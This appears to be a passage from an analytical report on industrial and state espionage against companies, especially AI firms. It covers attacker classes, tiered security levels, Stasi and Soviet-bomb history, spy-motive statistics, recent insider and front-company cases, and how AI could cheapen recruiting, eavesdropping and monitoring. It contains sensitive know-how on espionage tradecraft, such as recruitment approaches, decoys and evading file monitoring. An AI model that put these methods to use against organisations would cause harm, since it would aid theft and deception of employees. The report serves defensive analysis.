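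The 2024 experts largely agreed about digital intrusion. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human sources, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The ratings are therefore least reliable for state espionage, where outsiders also have the least evidence. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never been made public. Consulting these experts is a sensible response to the problem Hagen found in Grimes's work, which is that nobody can count the secrets that were never revealed, but it means everyone else has to rely on what the experts say.

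Both panels also had AI companies in mind, so some of their ratings may not apply to other industries. AI researchers change employers, talk at conferences and work with ideas that are often short enough to explain in a conversation. A chemical manufacturer whose process depends on years of practice probably has less to fear from one careless conversation and more from losing an experienced engineer. Misconfigured databases and exposed passwords are a problem in any industry, so the ratings for those routes should apply more widely.

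The largest problem with using these ratings here is their age. The participants gave them in May 2025, more than a year before publication, so they could not take the models of 2026 into account. One of the 44 methods is breaking the encryption or authentication that controls access, and by December 2026 AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The 2024 report warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and that some might change substantially.

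Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not forecast such changes or estimate what a theft would cost its victim. They point to Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), written for the AI 2027 project, as an example of forecasting that attempts numerical estimates.

### What protection costs in daily work

The 2026 team used the ratings to define five security levels, each designed to stop the attacker class with the same number. The team illustrates the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg, where an employee, Dr. Chen, wants to know how the secret training recipe depends on the data. At level 1, the company has standard protections, such as a second check at login, and Chen can open the whole recipe, as can anyone who steals any employee's login. At level 2, she asks her manager and gets a summary.

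At level 3 the compartments have codewords. For example, someone cleared for the recipe writes another team a summary that leaves out the techniques. The channel they send it through logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything before. Staff can't use their own laptops or USB sticks for research, must leave their desks clear, and face random checks. Defence contractors already follow rules like these.

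At Level 4, two people have to approve Chen's request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The rules also cover her private life, so she needs permission for foreign travel and has to report relationships that could expose her to pressure. She leaves her phone outside certain rooms and may have her bag searched on the way out. The company can also plant slightly altered versions of a recipe to see which one turns up elsewhere. It forbids external cloud-based coding assistants, which is easier for a company with its own models than for one that rents them.

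By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes to administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand to a meeting point, where two people must be present. Nobody works on such secrets from home, and some staff might have to live on site. Even then, the team says only that such a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that its equivalent level for model weights was not yet achievable.

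The 2026 report describes these burdens but doesn't measure them, so it can't show how much research a company would lose at each level. AI research may suffer more than most, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The 2024 experts had a related disagreement about how many people should have access to a model's weights, which is n in the formula for the number of holders. Some wanted to cut it to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

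Another difficulty is that secure buildings and staff vetting for the top levels can take years to set up. Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. A secret method that halves a company's computing needs therefore equals roughly eight months of average progress. The company would have to start on these security measures long before it knew which discoveries they would protect.

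### If AI supplies the labour

RAND defines its classes using numbers of people and months of work, and AI can now do some of that work. The following inference is based on RAND's definitions and appears in neither report.

Suppose "several days" means one working week, "several weeks" means four weeks, "several months" means six months, and "years" means three years. An OC3 operation would then take 260 person-weeks, an OC4 operation 5,200 and an OC5 operation 156,000. If AI could do a week of skilled work for less than the price in the last column, an attacker who spent their entire budget on AI could buy as much labour as the next class up uses.

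| Step up | Labour to buy | Budget | Price per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | 4 weeks | $1,000 | $250 |
| OC2 to OC3 | 260 weeks | $10,000 | $38 |
| OC3 to OC4 | 5,200 weeks | $1 million | $192 |
| OC4 to OC5 | 156,000 weeks | $10 million | $64 |

For comparison, an OC4 operation has at most about $1,900 for each person-week, assuming it spends nothing on equipment. AI would have to be about ten times cheaper than that, and as good as the people it replaces, before a crime syndicate could match a state service's labour. For an OC2 operation to match OC3 labour, AI would have to be about fifty times cheaper than the $1,900. These prices depend on the guesses about time (if "several months" means three, the $38 becomes $77), but they suggest that classes would merge at different times as AI gets cheaper.

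Attackers can buy software flaws unknown to the vendor instead of doing the work of finding them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a market price of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. The cheapest would use up the whole OC2 budget, and the most expensive costs more than twice what an OC3 group has. If AI can find such flaws for a few thousand dollars, both classes gain a method they could rarely afford. A leading state gains less, because it has often already paid for a collection of flaws that it can reuse.

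AI hardly changes the other requirements. It can't give a gang legal cover, so its members still risk arrest and have to weigh the expected penalty. It can't give them a telephone network to tap or a manufacturer willing to help, either. Even an amateur can afford the $180 USB cable that RAND says can take full control of a device, but somebody has to get it into the right office. AI also saves more time on some routes than on others. A thousand AI agents might search a company's software in a day, but a planted employee still needs a believable career and a front company still needs time to earn trust.

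AI can't lower the class of attacker needed for methods that amateurs can already use. But it can multiply the attempts, and the 2024 scores understate the danger from repeated attempts because each score is for a single operation. For states, cheap AI labour might mainly widen the list of targets, because a service that can run only a hundred or so serious operations a year has to choose its targets.

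Defenders can use AI too. Much of the burden at levels 3 and 4 is reading logs, checking transfers and writing safe summaries, all of which AI could do more cheaply. But an AI system that writes Chen a summary of the recipe must first read the recipe, so one more system then has access to the secret.

Within OC3, insiders may gain the most from AI. A disgruntled employee already has access but may lack the technical knowledge to find the most valuable files, understand them and copy them without setting off an alarm, and AI could supply some of that knowledge. An outside group has skill but lacks access, and AI mostly gives it more skill.

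## Archives and court files: employees who pass on secrets

RAND's experts ranked human sources as their top worry, but they were giving opinions about what could happen. Archives and court files record what insiders did, and one archive is complete enough to estimate the value of the information they passed on.

### What East Germany gained

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept an electronic register of the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West sent home. The register survived the fall of the regime by luck, and the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used it to find out whether spying had made East German industry more productive. Their working paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had labelled each item with keywords such as "Microcomputer"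 or "Optics". The economists matched the most common keywords to 16 branches of industry, which let them assign 151,627 items to a branch.

They compared the flow of items with total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, their equation is

change in the gap over the next three years = b × (items received in the past three years ÷ the branch's output) + other influences

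The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a negative b means that spying helped East Germany. The other influences include the initial gap and patent applications, which stand in for each country's own research. The working paper's main estimate of b is −0.049. By this estimate, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation, a measure of how much the flow typically varied) left the ratio about 7 percent lower three years later (0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069).

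The Stasi may have put more informants into branches that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson used two methods to address this. They predicted each branch's flow of information from the informants already active in 1970, and they looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, though the differences could be due to chance. The economists also found no clear link between the information the Stasi collected and the productivity of 18 other countries, as one would expect, since East Germany did not share the stolen information with them.

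The final version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), estimates that without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit of the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year. But the working paper's figures imply that productivity would have been only about 6 percent lower without it. The estimate for one standard deviation hardly changed between the two versions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2022), a Washington think tank, gives the later figure as 7.3 percentage points. The total seems to depend heavily on how the economists simulated an East Germany without spies, so it is much less certain than the finding that spying helped.

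Spying didn't close the gap with West Germany. The Stasi focused far more on computers and electronics than on any other branch, yet according to the working paper, West Germany's productivity lead there grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and would have reached 562 percent without espionage. East German firms also applied for fewer patents in the branches that received more stolen material. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, but Glitz and Meyersson think it was still worthwhile.

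Most of what the informants delivered was probably useless. From 1980, Stasi staff graded many of the items and gave only 2.8 percent of those the top mark. These had by far the largest effect per item, while the economists could detect no effect from items with an average grade. Yet items with a low grade seemed to help a little, so the grades were an imperfect guide to their value. The median informant delivered four items in a career, while the most productive, a source at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

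The material also helped more where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases where it was furthest behind, the effect of each item was too small to distinguish from zero. Each item narrowed the gap about twelve times as much in the quarter where it was closest, probably because engineers have to know a good deal already before they can use somebody else's secret.

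### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic programme had some of the best documents ever stolen. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Soviet scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and the two matching reports reassured them that the design was not American disinformation. In total, spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material.

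The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a copy of the American one, but it came four years after the American test. Thousands of engineers and workers first had to learn how to make plutonium in quantity and shape it into parts, and the first Soviet production reactor did not start up until June 1948. Only some of that delay came from having to acquire tacit knowledge, since a reactor takes time to build even for people who know how. Without any spies, the Soviet Union would probably still have had its own bomb within a few more years.

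The documents did help the Soviet Union get around a shortage. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the ore left to the Soviets was better suited to making plutonium than to making the simpler uranium bomb. Knowing that the plutonium design worked was therefore more useful to them than to a country with plenty of good ore. They also used the Smyth Report, an official American history of the bomb project published in August 1945, as a checklist of problems to solve, and spies supplied some of the sensitive details it left out.

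The Soviets also gained less than they might have from the tacit knowledge of George Koval, a Soviet agent who had worked inside the American project. After he returned to the Soviet Union, the authorities did not fully trust him, which limited how much they used his experience.

### How people become insiders

The best public collection of cases comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses press reports, books and court papers to analyse 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related offences, sorted by the year their offences began. The percentages below exclude people for whom the relevant information is missing.

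| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
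| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of these spies volunteered, often by walking into or telephoning an embassy. Of the 27 in the latest group who were recruited, 16 were recruited by foreign intelligence services, eight by friends and three by relatives. Friends can be very effective recruiters. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence had recruited in 1983, got to know Ana Montes when both were studying at Johns Hopkins University, judged that Montes would be willing to spy, and brought her to the Cubans. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for about 17 years.

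Recruiters can also find insiders among the people who apply to them. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes Yu Long, who worked at the research centre of United Technologies, an aerospace company. In 2013 Long applied to the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruited scientists from abroad, and the Chinese side asked for documents from Long's work to support the application. The authorities arrested Long in November 2014 after Long tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighter aircraft. Long pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Asking for proof of past work is a clever first step because it may seem an ordinary part of applying for a job.

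Spies earn little. Since 1990, nobody in Herbig's data has made a million dollars, and among the 50 people whose payment is known, only three made $100,000 or more. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were intercepted before they could deliver, and another quarter didn't want money. Company insiders may do better, because the buyer can offer them a share of a business. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola and later Eastman Chemical, stole formulas for coating food containers that had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. She and her Chinese partner received millions of dollars in grants for a company that she partly owned. A federal jury convicted her in April 2021 of economic espionage and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, among other charges.

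Payment can also keep a spy from leaving. Fuchs began for political reasons but later took money from Soviet intelligence. He said he had been told that the service used payment to bind its sources, and he took the money to prove his loyalty. Other sources stay because spying becomes part of their life. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba together for 30 years. Gwendolyn sometimes passed papers by swapping shopping carts with an agent in their local supermarket. After Kendall retired, an FBI agent posing as a Cuban asked the couple to start again, and Kendall said he thought it would be fun.

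Herbig finds it heartening that the share of long spying careers fell from 37 to 18 percent. Part of the fall may come from the database stopping in 2015. It can't include a five-year career that began in 2012, and it leaves out anyone who began in 1995 and remains undetected. Velazquez's indictment, for example, became public only in 2013, three decades after her recruitment.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has compiled a different list, which covers 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Hacking accounts for 46 percent of the cases with an identifiable actor and purpose. In 10 percent of those cases, the person involved was not Chinese, and was usually an American recruited by Chinese officials. CSIS gives no average time to discovery, but some of its cases lasted many years. Prosecutors concluded that Dongfan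 Chung, a former Boeing engineer whom they charged in 2008, had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979.

### Who is missing from court files

All these lists include only people who were caught, and they are probably not typical. Suppose 100 careful insiders and 100 careless ones are at work, and investigators catch five of the careful ones and 50 of the careless ones. The court files will then contain ten careless insiders for every careful one, so a reader could wrongly conclude that most insiders are careless. Prison sentences, failed deliveries and small payments are probably more common in such files than in espionage as a whole.

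Investigators' methods also affect what appears in the files. Herbig found no spies from before 1990 who had handed over material in a hotel room, but at least ten from later years who had. The number rose because the FBI had become good at staging false meetings in hotel rooms, where it could record what was said.

Unlike court files, the Stasi register includes informants whom nobody in the West ever identified, because it comes from the people who ran the spies. Glitz and Meyersson write that West Germany exposed very few of those engaged in industrial espionage, so a historian who had only West German court files would have seen a small and unsuccessful programme. But the register may overstate the value of its sources, since officers had reason to make them look useful.

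The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard governments pursue cases. An American strike force against technology theft, set up in early 2023, brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, and the Trump administration later disbanded it, according to *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of a *New York Times* investigation. A fall in such cases would therefore not necessarily mean fewer thefts.

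### Four recent company cases

The four cases below have reached very different legal stages, so they do not deserve equal confidence.

#### Linwei Ding

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department, he took over 2,000 pages on Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into new documents and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. He already had access to the material, and the hard part was getting it out unnoticed.

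#### Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company in return for keeping quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that police in the Indian city of Hyderabad had arrested a former agent.

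The agents could see customers' records in their ordinary work. Companies generally pay modest wages for this work, so a bribe did not have to be large to be tempting. The criminals were also hard for the police to reach. In the earlier example of a bribe, an attempt lost $170,000 on average because of a large expected penalty. Without any penalty, the same attempt would gain $30,000, or $50,000 if AI did the preparation for free. AI may therefore help criminals who bribe support staff from abroad more than it helps a foreign intelligence service, which has officers and other agents to lose.

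#### Rippling and Deel

Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025. It alleged that Deel had used an employee in Rippling's Dublin office as a spy, and that Rippling's records showed him repeatedly searching its internal chat system for information about Deel. To confirm its suspicion, Rippling sent senior people at Deel a letter that mentioned a chat channel supposedly containing embarrassing material about Deel. According to Rippling, the employee searched for that channel within hours, although he had no ordinary reason to know of it.

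The employee later said in a sworn statement in Ireland that Deel had paid him to pass on information. Deel denied wrongdoing and sued Rippling in turn. The account of the decoy comes from Rippling's complaint and is not a court finding.

#### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer, in October 2026. Euronews' *FBI arrest Saudi OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in office* (2026) reports that he allegedly wrapped a USB device in toilet paper and hid it by a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and a court released him in late November on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors then sought to revoke his release.

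Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that the Justice Department alleged he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. But his lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, and prosecutors say that what he meant to do with them is still under investigation. Even if they prove the charge, the case may have nothing to do with state espionage.

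### Approaches through personal relationships

CSIS writes that China "usually" recruits agents with sex or money. Herbig's data show a smaller role for sex, since a wish to please someone was the main motive in only 10 percent of cases among Americans who began spying since 1990. One of the clearest examples of this motive is Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, who began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student he had met at a defence conference. She asked for help with her research, and he sent her classified information. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to just over seven years in prison. Prosecutors neither charged nor named the woman, so the case does not establish whether anyone had sent her.

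That uncertainty is common. A Google engineer told the *New York Times* that a woman approached him at a gym in New York in 2026, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security staff later told him she was most likely a spy. One member of the security team estimated that suspected incidents of this kind had nearly doubled in a year, though warnings may have made staff quicker to report strangers.

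The most prominent allegation is that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang, an executive of the company Megaspeed who is said to have had an affair with Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. American officials believe this, according to press reports that Ma summarises. China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Jensen Huang wrote to congressional leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think that company secrets or national security were compromised.

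AI companies have reacted by hiring counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI's hiring rose from nine to 22 in a year. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures are a good measure of how worried the companies are, but not of how many spies they face. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also advised staff this year on precautions ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

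### What AI adds for a recruiter

None of the cases above shows AI helping anyone recruit an insider. Herbig's data end in 2015, before today's language models existed, and the Stasi register ends in 1989. We therefore have to work out what AI might add from the steps these records describe.

#### Finding candidates

A recruiter could use AI to search professional profiles, publications and public complaints about an employer for people with both access and a grievance. This only helps with people who would not have come forward on their own. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 66 people in Herbig's latest group whose route into espionage is known. If better searching had doubled that number and changed nothing else, the total would have risen by about a quarter.

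The increase could be larger for companies' secrets. An employee who wants to betray a country knows which embassy to contact, but a support agent at an outsourcing firm may not know who would pay for customer records until a buyer approaches them. AI could make that first approach much easier.

#### Making the approach

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says that recruiters rarely start by asking for secrets. They may start with a business introduction, at a conference, over a drink or on a dating app. Warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and repeated questions about sensitive business. AI can carry on many early conversations with targets at once, and the kind of coaching that Mulligan proposes for case officers could help a recruiter avoid showing those signs.

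The later stages have usually involved a person. Face-to-face meetings made up 57 percent of the recorded ways in which Herbig's latest group passed on information. Many insiders can now send a file instead, and a criminal who wants customer records may never need to meet the employee. But a source who is risking prison for years will probably want to know who they are dealing with. These records contain no evidence on whether such a source would trust an AI persona.

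#### Using recordings

Going through the recordings from a hidden device used to take a lot of work. If a recorder picked up 300 hours of meetings, mostly about budgets and holidays, a person would need more than seven working weeks just to listen to them. At the $0.006 a minute that OpenAI charged for automatic transcription in 2023, transcribing them would cost $108, and a language model could then search the text for technical terms or names. This makes a badly placed recorder more useful, because it can be worth collecting a hundred hours of irrelevant talk to get one useful minute.

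#### Absorbing stolen files

Assessing stolen material could take a lot of labour. The Stasi's science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, a year in which 15,658 items arrived. When staff did not grade an item on arrival, they typically graded it about four months later. A language model could read a year's intake in a small fraction of that time. Most of the economic benefit seems to have come from a few very good items, so finding those quickly would have been valuable. But an item's value depended partly on what East German factories could do with it, and the stolen papers alone would not have given a model that information.

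If AI can also supply some of the know-how that stolen papers leave out, the branches that were furthest behind might gain the most, which would reverse the pattern that Glitz and Meyersson found. But some secrets can't be used without physical equipment or materials, and no explanation could have given the Soviet Union a plutonium reactor in 1945. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, adds that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, so its experience may not carry over to firms that can buy most of what they need. Nobody can tell from these archives how much tacit knowledge a model could replace. Finding out would take an experiment in which engineers try to reproduce a process from the same documents with and without AI.

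### What monitoring of staff can detect

Employers can also use AI to check records of what employees opened, copied or searched for. The main difficulty is that spies are rare. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, calculated that between 1990 and 2019 the yearly chance of being identified as a spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person in the United States and 1 in 13.1 million for a native-born American. These figures leave out undetected spies, and the rate must be much higher among people with valuable secrets. Even at a far higher rate, though, spies would be hard to pick out from other employees.

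Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and that a company of 10,000 has a system that catches 90 percent of spies each year but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff. It will flag nine spies and about 100 innocent people. If AI can examine the context of each alert and cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, the system will flag only about ten innocent people, and nearly half of those flagged will be spies. So AI may help most by making each alert easier to check. These rates are invented, and the records here contain no measurement of how well AI monitoring of staff performs.

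The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's 2026 report gives a rough idea of the sorting involved. Contractors and universities sent the agency more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts, and it identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign interest in sensitive technology. That is roughly one incident for every eight reports, even though a person had found each contact odd enough to report.

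Singling out staff by origin is a poor way to find spies. Of the 1,485 spies the Cato Institute identified, 583 were born in the United States. The rate of spying was about six times as high among foreign-born people as among the native-born, but both rates were tiny. CSIS considers Chinese nationality a predictor of espionage for China, but says that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited.

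Rippling's decoy, if it worked as the company alleges, avoided most false alarms. Honest employees often open unusual files, but almost none would search for a channel they had no reason to know about. AI could make such traps easier to set by inventing many plausible ones, each shown to a different group of suspects. The traps only work if the insider's handler passes on the bait, which a cautious handler would not do.

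Coinbase's experience shows that detection can come too late. The company said that in the months before the ransom demand it had detected support agents looking at data without a business reason, and had fired them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the demand arrived. AI seems well suited to connecting scattered incidents, but by the time there are several to connect, some of the data has already been taken.

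Some thefts leave little for software to detect. Xiaorong You photographed secret documents on her screen to get around Coca-Cola's security measures. A recorder in a conference room needn't connect to the company's network. Memory is even harder to monitor, and it accounts for 14 percent of the forms in which Herbig's latest group passed on information, up from 5 percent in the earliest group. If a company gets much better at monitoring files, its remaining spies may therefore turn to cameras and conversation. Better monitoring would still help protect long documents such as source code, but not an idea that fits into a few sentences.

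Monitoring may also lead some employees to spy by making them resentful. Resentment, usually over treatment at work, was the main motive for 15 percent of the Americans who have begun spying since 1990. Employees who feel that their employer treats everyone as a suspect may also be less willing to report a colleague, and tips accounted for 22 percent of the known ways the authorities detected these spies.

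## Case records: front companies, false recruiters and false employees

A front company can get information from people who would never knowingly help a competitor or a foreign government. Someone who writes a paid report for a small consultancy may not know who is getting it, unlike an American who carries secret papers into a foreign embassy.

Organisations routinely deal with strangers. Universities question visiting speakers, consultancies pay experts for opinions, customers buy products and ask for specifications, and contractors send staff to work inside other companies. Because such requests are normal, an employee usually needs a reason to refuse one.

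The disguise also lowers the attacker's risk. In the earlier bribe example, the attempt lost $170,000 on average, mostly because one person in ten went to the police. Someone who turns down a vague consulting offer has much less to report. If a false company cut reports to one in a hundred and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would fall from $200,000 to $20,000, and the attempt would gain $10,000 on average.

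### Lecture invitations: Yanjun Xu and GE Aviation

Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, invited foreign aviation engineers to lecture in China so that he could obtain their employers' technology. The fullest account is the appeal judgment *United States v. Xu* (2024), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues targeted people at Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran, among others. He often posed as Qu Hui, a director of a provincial science association.

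Much of the cover was real. Xu arranged the visits with experts from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They met him beforehand to learn which technology he wanted, talked to the visitor, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask next.

In March 2017 a man who said he ran the university's international exchange office used LinkedIn to contact David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. Zheng was already planning to visit his family in China and agreed to give a lecture. He warned his hosts that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five of its training documents to his own computer without permission. He received $3,500 for his travel and the lecture. Xu later told him that the files he had provided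 contained "pretty good stuff".

The FBI began investigating the trip, for reasons the judgment does not give, and interviewed Zheng that November. Zheng agreed to cooperate and, on the FBI's instructions, offered Xu another meeting. Xu asked Zheng to bring his work computer and travelled to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

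The approach to GE lasted 13 months, and the FBI directed Xu's source for about the last five. GE put the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. To estimate the loss Xu intended, the trial judge assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year, which came to about $50 million. The $3,500 is tiny compared with either figure, but it excludes what the Chinese state had already paid for the university and the experts. A private attacker would have had to find substitutes for both.

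### Consultancies that pay for reports

On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized the web domains of 13 false consultancies. According to the FBI's affidavit, the operators began creating the sites in November 2023, so the scheme may have lasted up to 31 months. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork and other hiring sites, looking for people who held or had held security clearances. They paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed the writers for "insider" information. They had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the work look respectable and may have discouraged people from asking a colleague whether it seemed odd.

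No court has tested these allegations, and the operators deny that any foreign government was involved.

Setting up the companies can't have cost much. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites the affidavit as saying that some of the staff photographs were AI-generated and that the operators had taken others from real people and companies. At one firm, the supposed staff had the names of characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*.

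The sites were exposed mostly by how they paid people. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) quotes an FBI official who said that much of the information came from people who thought it strange to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online service. Some of them had presumably already written reports by then.

FDD also says that a Chinese operation tried to recruit federal workers affected by the mass layoffs of 2025. They were good targets because they needed work, still remembered what they had learned in their jobs, and no longer had an employer's security office to consult. Britain has given similar warnings. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in the country online. In November 2025 MI5 warned Parliament about two supposed recruiters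 on LinkedIn, and in June 2026 Britain joined the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a bulletin about fake jobs for foreign policy and defence analysts.

It is hard to tell how much the AI-generated photographs helped. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a false consultancy in 2018, years before AI could generate a convincing website in an afternoon. According to the facts he admitted when he pleaded guilty in 2020, he received more than 400 résumés, about 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. The Justice Department did not say how many people answered the 13 newer companies' advertisements. One practical advantage of a generated photograph over a stolen one is that an image search won't lead to a real owner.

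AI probably helps more with replacing a company after it has been exposed. According to FDD, when American authorities seized a group of false Russian news sites in 2024, the operators had them running again within 24 hours. Xu was imprisoned after his cover failed, but the operators of the consultancies lost 13 web addresses and the Justice Department announced no arrests.

### Private intelligence firms

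Companies and wealthy individuals can hire others to deceive people for them. The best-documented example is the Israeli firm Black Cube, which worked for the film producer Harvey Weinstein while he was trying to stop women and journalists from publicising allegations of sexual abuse. In May 2017 a Black Cube agent offered the actress Rose McGowan $60,000 to speak at a gala. The agent used the false name Diana Filip and claimed to work for Reuben Capital Partners, a fictitious London investment firm. McGowan was writing a memoir, and obtaining its contents was part of Black Cube's contract. The agent secretly recorded at least four meetings with her.

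The deception lasted about six months. Ronan Farrow exposed it in the *New Yorker* in November 2017 after obtaining Black Cube's contracts and emails. Black Cube said it always acted within the law. It invoiced $600,000 for its work for Weinstein, which included approaches to journalists.

That autumn, Black Cube's operatives also posed as recruiters and interviewed current and former employees of West Face Capital, a Toronto investment firm. They were working for a rival that was in a legal dispute with West Face. A job interview is a particularly good pretext because candidates expect to talk about past work and want to impress.

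The team specified in the Weinstein contract included "avatar operators", who were to create false identities on social media. AI could now do most of their work. It could not have replaced the agent who befriended McGowan in person, and a large part of the fee presumably paid for people like her. AI should therefore make online approaches affordable for many more clients, while friendships that take months of meetings stay expensive.

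### North Korean remote workers

North Korea places thousands of its citizens in remote programming jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The main purpose is to earn wages for the state, but the jobs also give the workers access to their employers' systems. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that workers had gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor through one such scheme. The FBI warned the same year that some workers were copying source code and demanding a ransom for it.

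Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, describes the case of John Kurrle, a 62-year-old defence contractor in Virginia with a top secret clearance, who let others apply for jobs in his name. He received the laptops employers sent and kept them running at his house, so that the workers could control them from abroad and appear to be in the United States. He says he did not know North Korea was involved.

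Between June and October 2025, the workers sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers, at salaries of $120,000 to $190,000. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Another employer, which wanted a software engineer for a military AI project, held a video call to confirm that its new hire was eligible to work and saw that he was clearly not the 62-year-old he claimed to be. It dismissed him before he did any work on the military contract, but it had already sent him a laptop and paid him almost $2,200 for 32 hours of introductory training.

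Other schemes have been far more successful. Christina Chapman of Arizona hosted laptops for workers who held jobs at more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2023. The workers earned about $17 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. That is about four or five months' pay at the salaries Kurrle's associates were offered, so they had plenty of time to look for confidential information. Chapman's scheme began before language models were good enough to help much.

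### AI in interviews and on the job

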